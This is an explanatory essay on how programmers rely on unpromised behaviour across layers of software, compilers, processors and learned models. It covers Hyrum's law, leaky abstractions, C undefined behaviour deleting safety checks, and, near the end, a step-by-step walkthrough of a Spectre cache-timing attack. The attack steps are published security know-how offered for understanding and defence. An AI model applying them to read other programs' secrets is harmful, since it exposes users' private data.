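# What programmers assume about processors, large software and learned models, and how far such systems can be understood

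## What is hidden beneath a program, and why?

Abstraction, in computing, means describing a system in simplified terms so that people can use it without knowing how it works inside. Nearly all programming depends on it. Someone who writes a web shop or a climate model relies on a programming language, an operating system, libraries of other people's code and a processor, usually without having looked inside any of them. Many programs now also use learned models, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules that someone wrote. Programmers can work this way because most of these parts come with a description of what they do. They make assumptions about whatever the description leaves out.

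In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, Lampson (2020) calls abstraction the most important idea in computing because human brains are too limited to track what a machine does in detail. On his account, a specification tells users everything they need to use a system and nothing about how it works. A component's interface is what its users are promised, and its implementation is how it does the work. A guarantee is behaviour stated in the specification, as opposed to behaviour that people have merely observed. In Lampson's example, users see a computer file as a sequence of bytes that they can read and write. This description omits the underlying data blocks, index blocks, caches, storage allocators and machinery for recovering from crashes.

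### One program, layer by layer

A program that adds up a table of small whole numbers, with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, needs about five lines in the language C. It sets a total to zero, then goes through each row column by column, adding each number to the total. Those lines are the source code, the only layer that the program's author sees in full. The definition of C determines what total the program must produce, but not how long it may take.

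A compiler translates C source code into machine instructions, the simple commands that a processor runs, such as copying a number from a memory address, adding it to another, or jumping back if a loop has not finished. The people who wrote the compiler know its translation rules but have never seen this particular program. The compiler must preserve the program's results but can change the steps, so it may make a loop that sums a list add several numbers at once, or remove the loop if nothing later uses the total.

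Compiled code is hidden from most programmers only because they do not look at it. George Neville-Neil, who writes a programming column under the pen name Kode Vicious, explains in *In Praise of the Disassembler* how a programmer can print out the instructions, or run them in a debugger and stop along the way to inspect the memory. He also complains that people with many years in the industry give him blank stares when he explains problems at this level.

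The instructions belong to an instruction set, the documented commands that form a processor's interface to software. Lampson paraphrases an old definition by the computer designer Gene Amdahl and his colleagues, in which a machine's architecture is what a programmer must understand to write a correct program for it, provided that the program's correctness does not depend on timing. The instruction set specifies that an addition gives the right sum, but generally not how long it takes. On a very small chip, a patient reader can work out both the result and the time. Kode Vicious recommends that beginners start with the eight-bit AVR chips found on hobbyists' boards, because their instruction set fits on a single page and each instruction takes one or two clock ticks.

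Larger processors do not allow this because of the layer below, the microarchitecture. This is the circuitry with which a particular processor carries out its instruction set, and manufacturers leave most of it undocumented. It includes caches, which keep copies of recently used data for quick access, and pipelines, which work on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. It also includes speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before it has determined whether the program needs them and discards the results if it does not. In the adding program, the processor will typically start the next addition before it has finished checking whether the loop is over. The manufacturer's engineers can see all this, but they promise only that a program of this kind will produce the same results as if its instructions had run one after another.

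The circuitry itself depends on electrons moving through silicon. Lampson has no patience with people who say that only bytes and machine instructions are real and the rest is illusion, since a physicist could say the same about everything above the electrons, including bytes and instructions.

Besides these layers, a program can depend on two other kinds of component. The programmer could replace the loop with a call to a library, a collection of ready-made code, and would then rely on its documentation. Or, if the numbers were the brightness values of a photograph, the program could pass them to a learned model that names the object in the picture. The program would call the model much as it calls a library, sending numbers and receiving a label, but no document specifies which label the model will give to which photograph. Its developers can report how often it was right on the photographs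 they tried, but that record of past behaviour does not guarantee what it will do with others.

### Why designers hide the inside

Much of this hiding is deliberate. Parnas (1972) argued for it in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using a small indexing program as an example. The program reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. From "programs hide decisions" it also makes "hide decisions programs" and "decisions programs hide".

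Parnas divided the work in two ways into modules, pieces for which different people can take responsibility. The first design follows the steps of the processing. One module reads, another shifts, a third sorts, a fourth prints, and a fifth runs them in order. They share tables in memory, where the characters are packed four to a machine word. In the second design, a single module stores the lines. The other modules call a function to get, for example, the third character of the second word in line seven, and the programmers who write them do not know how the text is stored in memory.

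Parnas then considered decisions that someone might later want to reverse. If characters are no longer packed four to a word, every module in the first design has to change, but only one in the second does. The same is true if the program stops keeping all the lines in main memory. Each module in the second design hides one such decision, which is why Parnas called the principle information hiding.

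Parnas pointed out that both designs could end up as exactly the same program once assembled. The hiding does not make the program run any better, and may slow it down, since a careless implementation of the second design spends much of its time on calls between modules. The benefit goes to the people who write, read and change the code. The evidence for this benefit is slender. The program is one that a good programmer could produce in a week or two, the second design had worked in a class project, and Parnas himself calls his judgement that it is easier to understand subjective. But anyone can check the argument about changes without an experiment, by going through the two designs.

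A year earlier Parnas had put the point more sharply, in a report that the blog post *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016) summarises. He argued that the connections between two modules are the assumptions each makes about the other. Good programmers use whatever they know. If they know that another module happens to keep its list sorted, they will rely on that, and nobody can then safely change the order. Parnas did not think that asking for restraint would help, so he proposed to withhold the information. The blogger wondered whether Parnas would still, in 2016, call it harmful to show a team's source code to other teams. Parnas replied in a comment that he would, and that the other teams should get interface documentation instead.

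Much therefore depends on the documentation, and Parnas's own example shows how easily it can specify too much. His second design specified the order of the circular shifts, although the programs using them did not need one. This ruled out an implementation that would have produced them in alphabetical order from the start, and he counted it as a design error. Users can also undermine a well-chosen interface by coming to depend on whatever behavior they observe, whether or not it was promised. Programmers call this tendency Hyrum's law.

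### Where the inside shows through

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software company founder, described the limits of this hiding in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, a 2002 post on his blog Joel on Software. His law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." One of his examples is reading a large two-dimensional array, as the adding program does.

The table is stored in memory row after row. Operating systems handle memory in blocks called pages, often 4,096 bytes long, so at four bytes per number each row of this table can fill one page. If the program reads by rows, it uses all 1,024 numbers on a page before moving to the next, and visits 1,024 pages in all. If it reads by columns, each number is on a different page from the last, so the program switches pages more than a million times. If the whole table doesn't fit in memory, each switch may cause a page fault,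 where the operating system must fetch the page from disk, which is very slow. The two versions give the same total and differ only in the order of two lines of source code. Reading by columns can still be slower on a current machine with plenty of memory, because caches also fetch neighbouring data together.

Spolsky found leaks in many other places. Some databases ran a query much faster when the programmer added a condition that the others already implied. TCP, which delivers data reliably over an unreliable network, cannot deliver anything if the cable has been severed. He concluded that abstractions save programmers time when working but not when learning, because anyone who has to deal with a leak must know what the abstraction was hiding.

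Spolsky's law is loose. He supports it with a list of cases, and the word "non-trivial" lets a defender dismiss any counterexample as trivial. The cases also differ in kind. The slow loop breaks no guarantee, because nobody promised a speed. The severed cable shows a flaw in a description of TCP that promises delivery without mentioning failure, and Lampson lists what happens in a failure among the important details that specifications tend to omit. Lampson accepts that leaks are generally unavoidable, especially in running time. He defends some of them because users may need to know something about how a system works inside to make their programs fast. But he warns that running time, power consumption and cache use can reveal secrets even though the specification mentions none of them.

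Parnas wanted programmers not to know how the hidden parts of a system work, while Spolsky and Kode Vicious want them to learn it. They disagree less than it seems, because Parnas worried about programmers writing code that relies on the inside of another module, while the other two are concerned with finding out why something has failed or become slow. A programmer who reads the table by rows because she knows about pages has used hidden information, but this is harmless because the total will still be right on a machine that manages memory differently, though the speed advantage may be lost.

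### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Philosophers of science call this opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result should be believed. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. The compiled code of the adding program is opaque to most people who write C, but it need not be opaque to an engineer who has just read it.

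Taken strictly, the word "all" makes almost every program opaque to almost everyone. The word "relevant" softens this standard. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds trivial. Similarly, the layout of the pages is irrelevant to someone checking whether the total is correct, but it is the main thing to know for someone asking why the program is slow. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when a person could not know all the relevant elements because of the kind of being they are. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, though whether that opacity can be overcome is disputed.

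Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people may take opacity as either a property of AI systems or the situation of the humans who deal with them. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention complexity, lack of technical skill and secrecy as reasons a system may be a black box. They cite COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It is a black box because it is proprietary, and its documentation suggests that complexity is not the obstacle.

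Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and identifies three things that even skilled people with full access may not know. The first is the algorithm, the overall procedure the program follows, whatever language it is written in. The second is how the code realises that algorithm. The third is the particular run, on particular hardware with particular data. Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others.

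Creel illustrates the distinction with examples. Python users can call a ready-made integration function that accepts their data and returns a number but performs a different calculation from the one they intended. The mistake is hard to find by tracing their own code, because it comes from a mismatch between what they expected and what somebody else's code does. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages, and the comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. Her example of the third kind of ignorance is telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data without leaving any trace in the algorithm or the code.

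Creel wrote about scientific software, but her scheme also fits a processor if circuits take the place of code. Outsiders know the procedure in outline, since the manual states what each instruction does and textbooks explain caches and speculation. They mostly do not know how a given chip implements it, in large part because of secrecy, which Creel leaves out. They also cannot normally see what the caches held at a given moment in a particular run, or which instructions the processor ran and then discarded.

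The developers of a large program, by contrast, can read all its code. Creel argues that they must also understand how the code as written produces the result, and the program's size can prevent that. They may even lose track of the overall algorithm. Climate models grow over the years as scientists add parts for oceans, ice or vegetation, and to make the parts work together they add kludges, local fixes with no theoretical justification. A tidy description of the model may then no longer match what it computes. The particular run is often the easiest of the three to recover, provided that someone has kept the logs and the input.

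The algorithm is the least understood part of a learned model. One of the earliest neural networks, the perceptron of 1958, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. One can tell from these three numbers that the perceptron computes the logical operation AND. A modern network has many layers of such units, of several kinds. Someone who has the weights can still, at least for a smaller network, calculate how every unit responds to a picture and so predict the label. Creel grants that in this sense one knows how the code realises the algorithm. But the calculation does not explain why the network classified the picture correctly, or how much each unit contributed. The developers understand the learning procedure, because they wrote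 it, but not the procedure that the network has learned. As with any other program, a single run also raises questions about hardware and input data.

Learned models differ from written code in where their details come from. Training usually starts from arbitrary numbers and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on a set of examples. Anyone with the resulting file can read that a certain parameter is, say, 0.0173, but nobody chose that value for a reason they could state. Written code can be obscure too, and the programmer who wrote a kludge may have left without explaining it, but it had a purpose that a colleague may be able to reconstruct.

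Program code can also be hard to understand, so the difference between designed programs and learned models does not come from one being text and the other numbers. Creel describes genetic programming, in which candidate programs compete at a task, and the fittest exchange pieces and mutate randomly before the next round. The result is ordinary code that people can read line by line, yet they can still find its algorithm hard to understand. Each module in Parnas's second design hides a decision that its designer could disclose to anyone who asked, whereas no such decision lies behind a single parameter of a learned model.

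## How do programmers come to depend on behaviour nobody promised?

A programmer can learn what a component does by reading its documentation or by trying it out. Trying it out is often quicker, but it doesn't show which behaviour is guaranteed and which is accidental. In Parnas's example, a module happens to keep its list sorted. A programmer who sees only the output cannot tell whether anyone promised that order, and code that needs a sorted list works either way.

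Running the same version of the code again, even a thousand times, cannot show whether its behaviour is promised or accidental. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. A list is certain to come back sorted if the author has promised sorting and kept the promise, and equally certain to if this version always sorts by accident. Running a different version or using a different machine could help, because the accident might turn out differently there, but the next version usually does not exist yet when the programmer writes the code.

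The 2021 blog post *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* describes a common case in Java. A hash table stores each item at a position computed from the item's key, so items are quick to find but in no meaningful order. The documentation for Java's HashMap does not guarantee any particular order, or even that the order will stay the same over time. In practice the order stays the same for years and changes only with some major versions of Java.

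Programmers come to depend on this order, mostly by accident. Someone testing a method that returns three items may require them in the order they happened to appear. Others depended on the order in which JUnit, a testing tool, ran their tests. JUnit did not guarantee any order, but the tests all passed if the one that always ran first also prepared data for the others. A company that moves all its code to a new version of Java may find thousands of these dependencies.

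### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, encountered this problem so often that his colleague Titus Winters named a law after him. The law concerns application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of functions that components offer to other programs. According to the law, once an API has enough users, the promises in its contract do not matter, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody."

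In SE Radio's *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Wright traced Hyrum's Law to years of maintenance work across Google's code. His team would change a comment or a log message, and tests would fail somewhere else. Once, while reorganising a basic library for handling files, they edited a comment, which changed the line numbers of the code below it. Somebody had copied an error message into a test word for word, including the line number where the error arose. That test, which Wright considered bad practice, failed.

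A calculation illustrates why the number of users matters. Suppose a component has 50,000 users, and each relies on some accidental behaviour with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. The chance that a given user does not rely on it is 0.9999, so the chance that at least one user does is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3%. With 1,000 users it would be about 9.5%, and with ten users only 0.1%. But components have many accidental behaviours. If 1,000 users each have the same small chance of relying on any of 50 of them, there are again 50,000 opportunities, and the chance that somebody relies on something is again 99.3%.

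These probabilities are invented, and real users are not independent, because they copy code from one another. For the same average rate of reliance, copying makes it more likely that nobody relies on a given accidental behaviour, but also that many people do if anyone does. The law also matters less for most components than for Google's core libraries, because most have few users. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025), a study of C libraries, counted 2,520 dependencies, of which 82% had fewer than ten users and only two had more than 1,000.

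The maintainer of a popular component can respond to this dependence in several ways. Reporting thousands of faulty tests to the teams that own them fixes those tests, but the next upgrade will bring more. JUnit's developers gave in and guaranteed a test order that matched what people were used to. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* describes engineers who changed their copy of Java so that hash tables came out in a different order each time a program started. Tests that depended on the order failed at once, and after their owners had repaired them, nobody could come to rely on it again. Python made a similar change its default in 2012, and Go has behaved this way since its first full release that year.

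Randomising the order is a variant of Parnas's proposal to withhold information. It works even on programmers who never read the documentation, though someone could still come to depend on the order being random, for example as an easy way to pick an item at random.

Programmers quote Hyrum's law far more often than anyone tests it. *What the Literature on Two "Laws" Can Tell About Theorization* (2026), a literature review not yet peer-reviewed, examined how researchers and practitioners use this law and Spolsky's law of leaky abstractions. Most of the publications argued for the laws, some argued against them, and only one evaluated either law empirically. The support is therefore largely experience like Wright's, which is good evidence that such breakages happen at Google but weak evidence of how often they happen elsewhere.

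The law is about large numbers of users, so a small sample can seem to contradict it. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) looked at 50 dependent projects per library and found that they used on average only 16% of its public methods, the functions it offers to outsiders. Projects can't depend on the quirks of methods they don't call. But more projects would probably call some of the remaining methods, because use can be scattered. In one library, Apache HttpComponents Client, the 50 projects between them called 1,308 of the 2,923 methods, and 1,085 of those had only one user among the 50. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* cites earlier work that reconciles the low average with the law, finding that enough clients will together use every function in some libraries, although a much smaller set would satisfy most clients.

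The law's "all" is still an exaggeration, and because the law requires "a sufficient number" of users, its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying that there were too few. A maintainer can still draw a weaker conclusion from it. If a component is widely used, the fact that nobody promised a behaviour is little reason to think that changing it is safe.

### The null check that disappeared

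In Wright's cases, users relied on accidental behaviour that maintainers then found hard to change. Developers of C and C++ compilers, by contrast, have changed behaviour that users relied on, without warning.

The C standard, which defines the language, classes some program actions as undefined behaviour. It sets no requirements for what happens when a program performs one of them, so a compiler may assume that the program never does. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) reports that C and C++ have hundreds of such cases. Some are errors that would take a lot of computation to detect, such as reading past the end of an array. Others are operations that give different results on different processors. Shifting the bits of a 32-bit number 1 to the left by 32 places gives 0 on ARM and PowerPC processors but 1 on Intel's x86 family. To give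 the same result on all of them, a compiler would have to add instructions that check the size of each shift.

The LLVM Project (2011), which develops the compiler clang, explained on its blog that the designers of C accepted undefined behaviour because they wanted an extremely efficient language. Java's designers gave up some speed to get the same behaviour everywhere. The project did not call either aim the right one, but said that C programmers should understand what undefined behaviour is.

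A fault in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, became the best-known illustration in 2009. A pointer in C is a variable that holds a memory address. A null pointer points to nothing, and reading memory through one is undefined behaviour. The code for a virtual network device contained these lines:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads a value from the record that the pointer `tun` points to. The second tests whether `tun` is null, and if it is, the third returns an error. The programmer should have put the test before the read. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) explains how the compiler gcc turned this small mistake into a security hole.

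The first line dereferences `tun`, so the program has undefined behaviour if `tun` is null. The compiler may assume that this never happens. The test on the second line would then always be false, so gcc deletes both the test and the return.

A general rule permits this deletion. A compiler may replace a piece of code if, for every possible input, either the old and new programs give the same result without undefined behaviour, or the old program already had undefined behaviour. If `tun` is not null, removing the test changes nothing. If `tun` is null, the first line already has undefined behaviour, so the standard permits any outcome.

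The kernel normally blocks access to memory at address zero, so a null `tun` would stop the current process at the first line. But attackers sometimes found ways to make that memory accessible. The first line then succeeded, and the test on the second line would have stopped the attack. Without that test, the kernel continued and wrote to an address based on `tun`, which gave an attacker a way to gain privileges on the machine.

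A programmer reviewing the source code would have seen the test, since gcc removed it only from the machine instructions, which Kode Vicious complains that programmers rarely read. Ordinary use would not have revealed the loss either, because the program behaves the same with or without the test when the pointer is valid. Compilers do have bugs, such as one that degraded the answers of the language model Claude in 2025, but the standard permits what gcc did here.

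### What C programmers believe

The kernel programmer had made a mistake, but other programmers rely on undefined behaviour deliberately, because they think it works. *What is C in practice?* (Memarian and Sewell, 2016) reports a survey of such beliefs among C programmers. The survey ran from April to September 2015 and had 15 questions about memory and pointers. Its 323 respondents were reached mainly through compiler and operating-system mailing lists and a blog; 230 reported expertise in systems programming with C and 64 in compiler internals. For most practices, the survey asked whether they would work in normal C compilers and whether respondents knew of real code that relied on them; it did not ask what the standard allows.

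One question was about a pointer that moves outside an array and returns before the program uses it to access memory. The standard leaves the behaviour undefined as soon as the pointer goes too far, even if it never causes a wrong access. Of the respondents, 73% thought such code would work, 13% thought it would work only sometimes, and 4% thought it would not work. A third knew of real code that relied on it. A gcc developer replied that this is unsafe because compilers may optimise on the assumption that pointers stay within bounds.

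Opinion was more divided on variables that a program reads before giving them a value. About 43% chose undefined behaviour, which lets the compiler do anything to the program, while 35% expected an arbitrary value that would stay the same if the program read it again. Several compiler writers gave an answer between the two, that any calculation with the value would have an unpredictable result.

The survey also asked about two record types that begin with the same fields, and whether a program may use a pointer to one type to read those fields in the other. Of the respondents, 69% said that this works, and half knew of code that does it. One respondent wrote that the standard permits it, but Memarian and Sewell noted that it does not. An anonymous respondent thought the practice so common that no compiler developer would dare to break it. This respondent expected the reliance that Hyrum's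 law describes to protect the behaviour, and may well be right, because compiler developers also have users whose programs must keep running.

The survey does not measure how many C programmers are wrong. Many of the "yes" answers were probably correct for the compilers of the day, whatever the standard permitted. The respondents were volunteers with unusual expertise, and the questions were sometimes unclear. Shape of Code's *A survey of opinions on the behavior of various C constructs* (2016), written by a participant, reports that he sometimes had to guess what a question meant and that many respondents were compiler writers, some apparently not of C compilers. Still, if even these people disagreed about whether common practices work, less specialised programmers are unlikely to have a firmer basis for their assumptions.

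### Looking for checks that compilers may delete

Wang and colleagues studied compilers and code instead of opinions, and began by testing 12 well-known compilers on six short safety checks of the kinds found in real programs. One check was `x + 100 < x`, where x is a signed integer, a whole number that can be positive or negative. Many programmers use this form to detect overflow because they expect a sum too large for the computer's number format to wrap around to a negative number. But signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so a compiler may assume that x + 100 is always larger than x and delete the check.

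The newest tested version of each of the 12 compilers deleted at least one of the six checks. A version of gcc from 2001 deleted one and a version from 2013 deleted five, so recompiling a program with a newer version could remove checks that had worked for years. Some compilers deleted checks even at their lowest optimisation level, so the common remedy of turning the level down does not always work.

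The researchers built a tool, Stack, to find such code automatically. They imagined a dialect of C, called C*, in which undefined operations do what programmers tend to expect. For example, numbers wrap around when they overflow, and a null pointer is address zero. They define code as unstable if a compiler may replace it with something else under the rules of C but not under those of C*. Stack approximates this by simplifying a program twice, first without and then with the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. It reports any code that it can remove or simplify only with that assumption.

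Between July 2012 and March 2013, Stack checked operating systems, databases and other widely used software, and developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs it found. In the Debian archive, a large collection of free software, Stack reported unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++ code, or about 40%.

The 40% figure is based on reports from a tool, Stack, not on confirmed faults. The researchers checked the reports for two programs by hand and found few false alarms. For Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of users on a network, the developers confirmed and fixed all 11. For the database Postgres, 4 of 68 reports concerned checks that really were unnecessary, and another 26 concerned code that none of the 12 compilers yet broke. Stack also missed three of ten known examples from real systems. The share of packages that were vulnerable in 2013 was probably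 well below 40%, since many reports will have concerned code that compilers did not yet break.

One of the Postgres bugs shows how testing can confirm a wrong belief. A 64-bit signed integer holds values from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. Dividing −2^63 by −1 should give 2^63, which is one too large, so the division is undefined behaviour. The Postgres developers expected the result to wrap around to −2^63, and they checked for this after the division. In 2006 they tried the case and concluded that it "seemed OK." Wang and colleagues believe the developers tested on a 32-bit Intel machine, where the compiler calls a library function that does return −2^63. On 64-bit Intel machines, the processor's division instruction halts the program instead, so anyone allowed to query the database could crash the server with this one division.

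Wang and colleagues proposed that the program check before dividing whether the dividend is −2^63 and the divisor is −1. The Postgres developers preferred their own repair, which detects −2^63 by checking whether a number keeps its sign when negated, even though negating −2^63 is also undefined behaviour. None of the 12 compilers deleted this check, but gcc already deleted a closely related one in another program.

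### Whose mistake is it?

Kernel developers and other C programmers have complained about such deletions for years. Wang and colleagues collected remarks in which programmers call the compilers' behaviour baffling and accuse gcc of creatively reinterpreting the basic meaning of C. Someone who writes an overflow check plainly wants the program to check for overflow. Compiler writers answer that the standard allows these optimisations, many compilers use them, and programmers should fix their broken code.

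The compiler writers are right about what the standard says, and the null check in Linux was clearly a programming error. They also point out that a compiler cannot easily distinguish a test the programmer needs from a superfluous one, and that many ordinary optimisations remove superfluous tests. But the standard permits these deletions without requiring them. For `x + 100 < x`, a compiler could use the overflow signal that many processors provide and do what the programmer meant. It could also print a warning when it removes something surprising. Wang and colleagues want programmers to avoid undefined behaviour, compiler writers to reconsider aggressive optimisations, and language designers to leave less undefined.

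Linux has partly opted out. Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer, listed the options that the kernel passed to gcc in a 2018 mailing-list message replying to an essay by David Chisnall on C. Two of them address the problems above, as Ts'o (2018), in *PDP-11 legacy, C, and modern architectTures*, reports them:

- `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` tells gcc not to assume that a pointer is valid because the program has already used it, so that a later test for null survives.
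- `-fno-strict-overflow` tells gcc to treat overflow in signed integers and pointers as wrapping around, so that checks such as `x + 100 < x` survive.

With these options, gcc's developers promise behaviour that is not guaranteed by the standard, much as JUnit's developers did when they specified the order of tests. The kernel's programmers in effect write in a dialect a little closer to C*. Wang and colleagues noted that the options they examined could make programs slower and did not cover some kinds of undefined behaviour, including those involving shifts and division. Other compilers may not support these options or may interpret them differently.

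Ts'o blamed customers, rather than compiler writers, for aggressive compilers. He argued that customers buy speed, whatever they say about security and robustness. He also pointed out that nobody is forced to use these optimisations, and that programs which spend most of their time waiting for memory or disks may gain little from them.

Researchers can measure how much these optimisations speed programs up. Nuno Lopes, who has long worked on this part of LLVM, thought the gain was not negligible. In a January 2023 message, *Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, he pointed to a loop that ran 39% faster and suggested measuring each kind of undefined behaviour separately. Two years later he and Lucian Popescu published such a study. They switched off many of these optimisations in clang and ran benchmark programs on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. On the whole, the programs did not run significantly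 faster with the optimisations on. Where switching them off did slow a program down, Popescu and Lopes found that they could often recover the speed by making small improvements to other optimisations, or by optimising the whole program together when joining its parts.

This evidence, which comes partly from someone who had defended the optimisations, weakens the compiler writers' practical argument but does not eliminate it. A program that spends its time in a loop like Lopes's example may still run considerably slower without the optimisations, whatever the average across benchmarks. But for most programs, the case for deleting safety checks now looks weaker than programmers have generally supposed.

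### Why the gap goes unnoticed

People who depend on behaviour nobody promised usually do not know it. Psychologists have studied a related kind of overconfidence, about how household objects work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure used by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale for how well they understood something, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding of those four items again.

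The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so a general tendency to overrate oneself doesn't fully explain it.

People may confuse two kinds of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes knowing how to operate a device from knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, programmers use hash tables and compilers successfully every day, and this may feel like knowing how those tools work.

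None of these experiments tested programmers, so the comparison is an inference. It fits the Postgres case fairly well because the developers had a definite but wrong idea of what division does, and a successful test gave them no reason to explain where the result came from. Asking programmers to explain their code might make them more careful, but it would not necessarily reveal which assumption was wrong. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that people also lower their rating of how well they understand one thing after trying to explain something unrelated, so explaining may just reduce confidence in general.

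Scientists also think they understand more than they do, according to Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. They suggest that people may mistake what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system for their own knowledge, and they expect this illusion to grow as access becomes easier. A source that seems authoritative can add to the illusion by giving a shallow explanation that readers take for a deep one.

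Haaf and colleagues objected that the essay sometimes lacks precision, which could itself foster illusions of understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questioned whether incomplete explanations amount to an illusion at all. He argued that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists who treat theirs as provisional are not deceived about them. To find out where scientists are deceived, he recommended stating predictions in advance and writing theories as formal models.

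Programmers could apply Heck's distinction to their own work. Most of them can't avoid being ignorant of how gcc optimises a program, and this is often harmless. The Postgres developers went wrong because they assumed a particular result. Such a specific assumption can be written down and checked. Stack does this for C. It compares how a program behaves under the rules programmers tend to assume and under those of the standard, and reports the lines where the difference matters.

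## Which assumptions about processors have failed?

Stack could compare programmers' beliefs about C with a written standard. Processors also come with a written description, the instruction set, but it leaves out most of the microarchitecture. Programmers have made their own assumptions about the rest, which seemed too obvious to question: that work the processor discards leaves no trace, that memory operations take effect in the order the program lists them, that the time an instruction takes is known, and that arithmetic is correct. Manufacturers promise only the last of these, and all four have turned out to be false on processors in everyday use.

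### Discarded work leaves no trace

Speculative execution is useful because a number from main memory may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. If the program's next step depends on that number, the processor saves a copy of its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on, and continues along a guessed path. If the guess is wrong, it restores the registers and takes the other path. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, note that people had seen no security risk in wrong guesses, because the processor undoes their results, but the attacks they describe exploit effects that it does not undo.

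In slides for a 2019 talk, also called *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019) work through an example with two lines of C:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 512];
```

The first line is a bounds check. `array1` has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the program should read from it only if x is in that range. The code belongs to a trusted program, but an attacker can choose x. The program also stores a secret further along in its memory, and the secret's first byte is 9.

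1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of x. The branch predictor, a circuit that keeps a record of how earlier tests turned out, now predicts that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies an x that points to the secret, at a moment when `array1_size` is not in the cache. The processor has to wait for it, and meanwhile assumes that x is valid.
3. On this path the processor reads the secret byte, 9, multiplies it by 512 and loads entry 4,608 of `array2`. The load copies that part of `array2` into the cache.
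4. `array1_size` arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the 9 and the loaded value, but leaves the copy in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read entries 0, 512, 1,024 and so on. Entry 4,608 comes back quickly because it is in the cache, and 4,608 divided by 512 is 9.

A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 256 measurements to find it and can then move on to the next byte. Caches typically copy memory in lines of 64 or 128 bytes, so multiplying the byte by 512 ensures that each possible value corresponds to a different line.

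In terms of the instruction set, the program only rejected an invalid x. Kocher and colleagues nevertheless used this general method to read the entire memory of a test program. They also wrote a JavaScript program that could read the memory of the browser running it. The attacks worked on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based chips in popular phones.

No single component was clearly at fault. According to the slides, the branch predictor learned from history as intended, the processor restored its registers correctly, the reads fetched data that the victim program was allowed to read, and caches are allowed to hold data. In the slides' words, "everything complies with the architecture specs." The specifications did not guarantee that anything would stay secret from other programs, so software developers had to guess. Kocher and colleagues call the developers' position hopeless, because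 even a program tested on every existing chip may leak on a future one.

Programmers can block the attack with an instruction that makes the processor wait until it knows the result of the check, but this gives up the speed that speculation was meant to provide. For protection applied throughout a program, *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) puts the performance overhead at 74% with these instructions and 27% with a hardware design that hides speculative loads until they are safe. In practice, programmers mostly protect selected places, which slows the program much less but requires them to find every place that matters.

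Defences have also introduced their own assumptions. Some neutralise the branch predictor before the operating system's kernel relies on it. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations* reports that MIT researchers used a timer to interrupt the kernel after the predictor was neutralised but before the kernel relied on it, which let them mistrain the predictor again. On an AMD machine running Linux, they extracted kernel memory, including password hashes, at about five bytes per second. Another 2026 attack involves just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs. According to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*, the processor may still jump to targets it learned from code that the compiler has since replaced.

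In 2018 Kocher and colleagues argued that sound solutions would require changing instruction sets to specify what information a processor may and may not leak. Researchers have since worked on such contracts between hardware and software.

### Memory operations take effect in program order

Most processors now have several cores, each of which can run its own sequence of instructions, called a thread. Suppose that two variables in shared memory, x and y, both start at 0, and two threads run at about the same time:

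```
Thread A            Thread B
write 1 to x        write 1 to y
read y              read x
```

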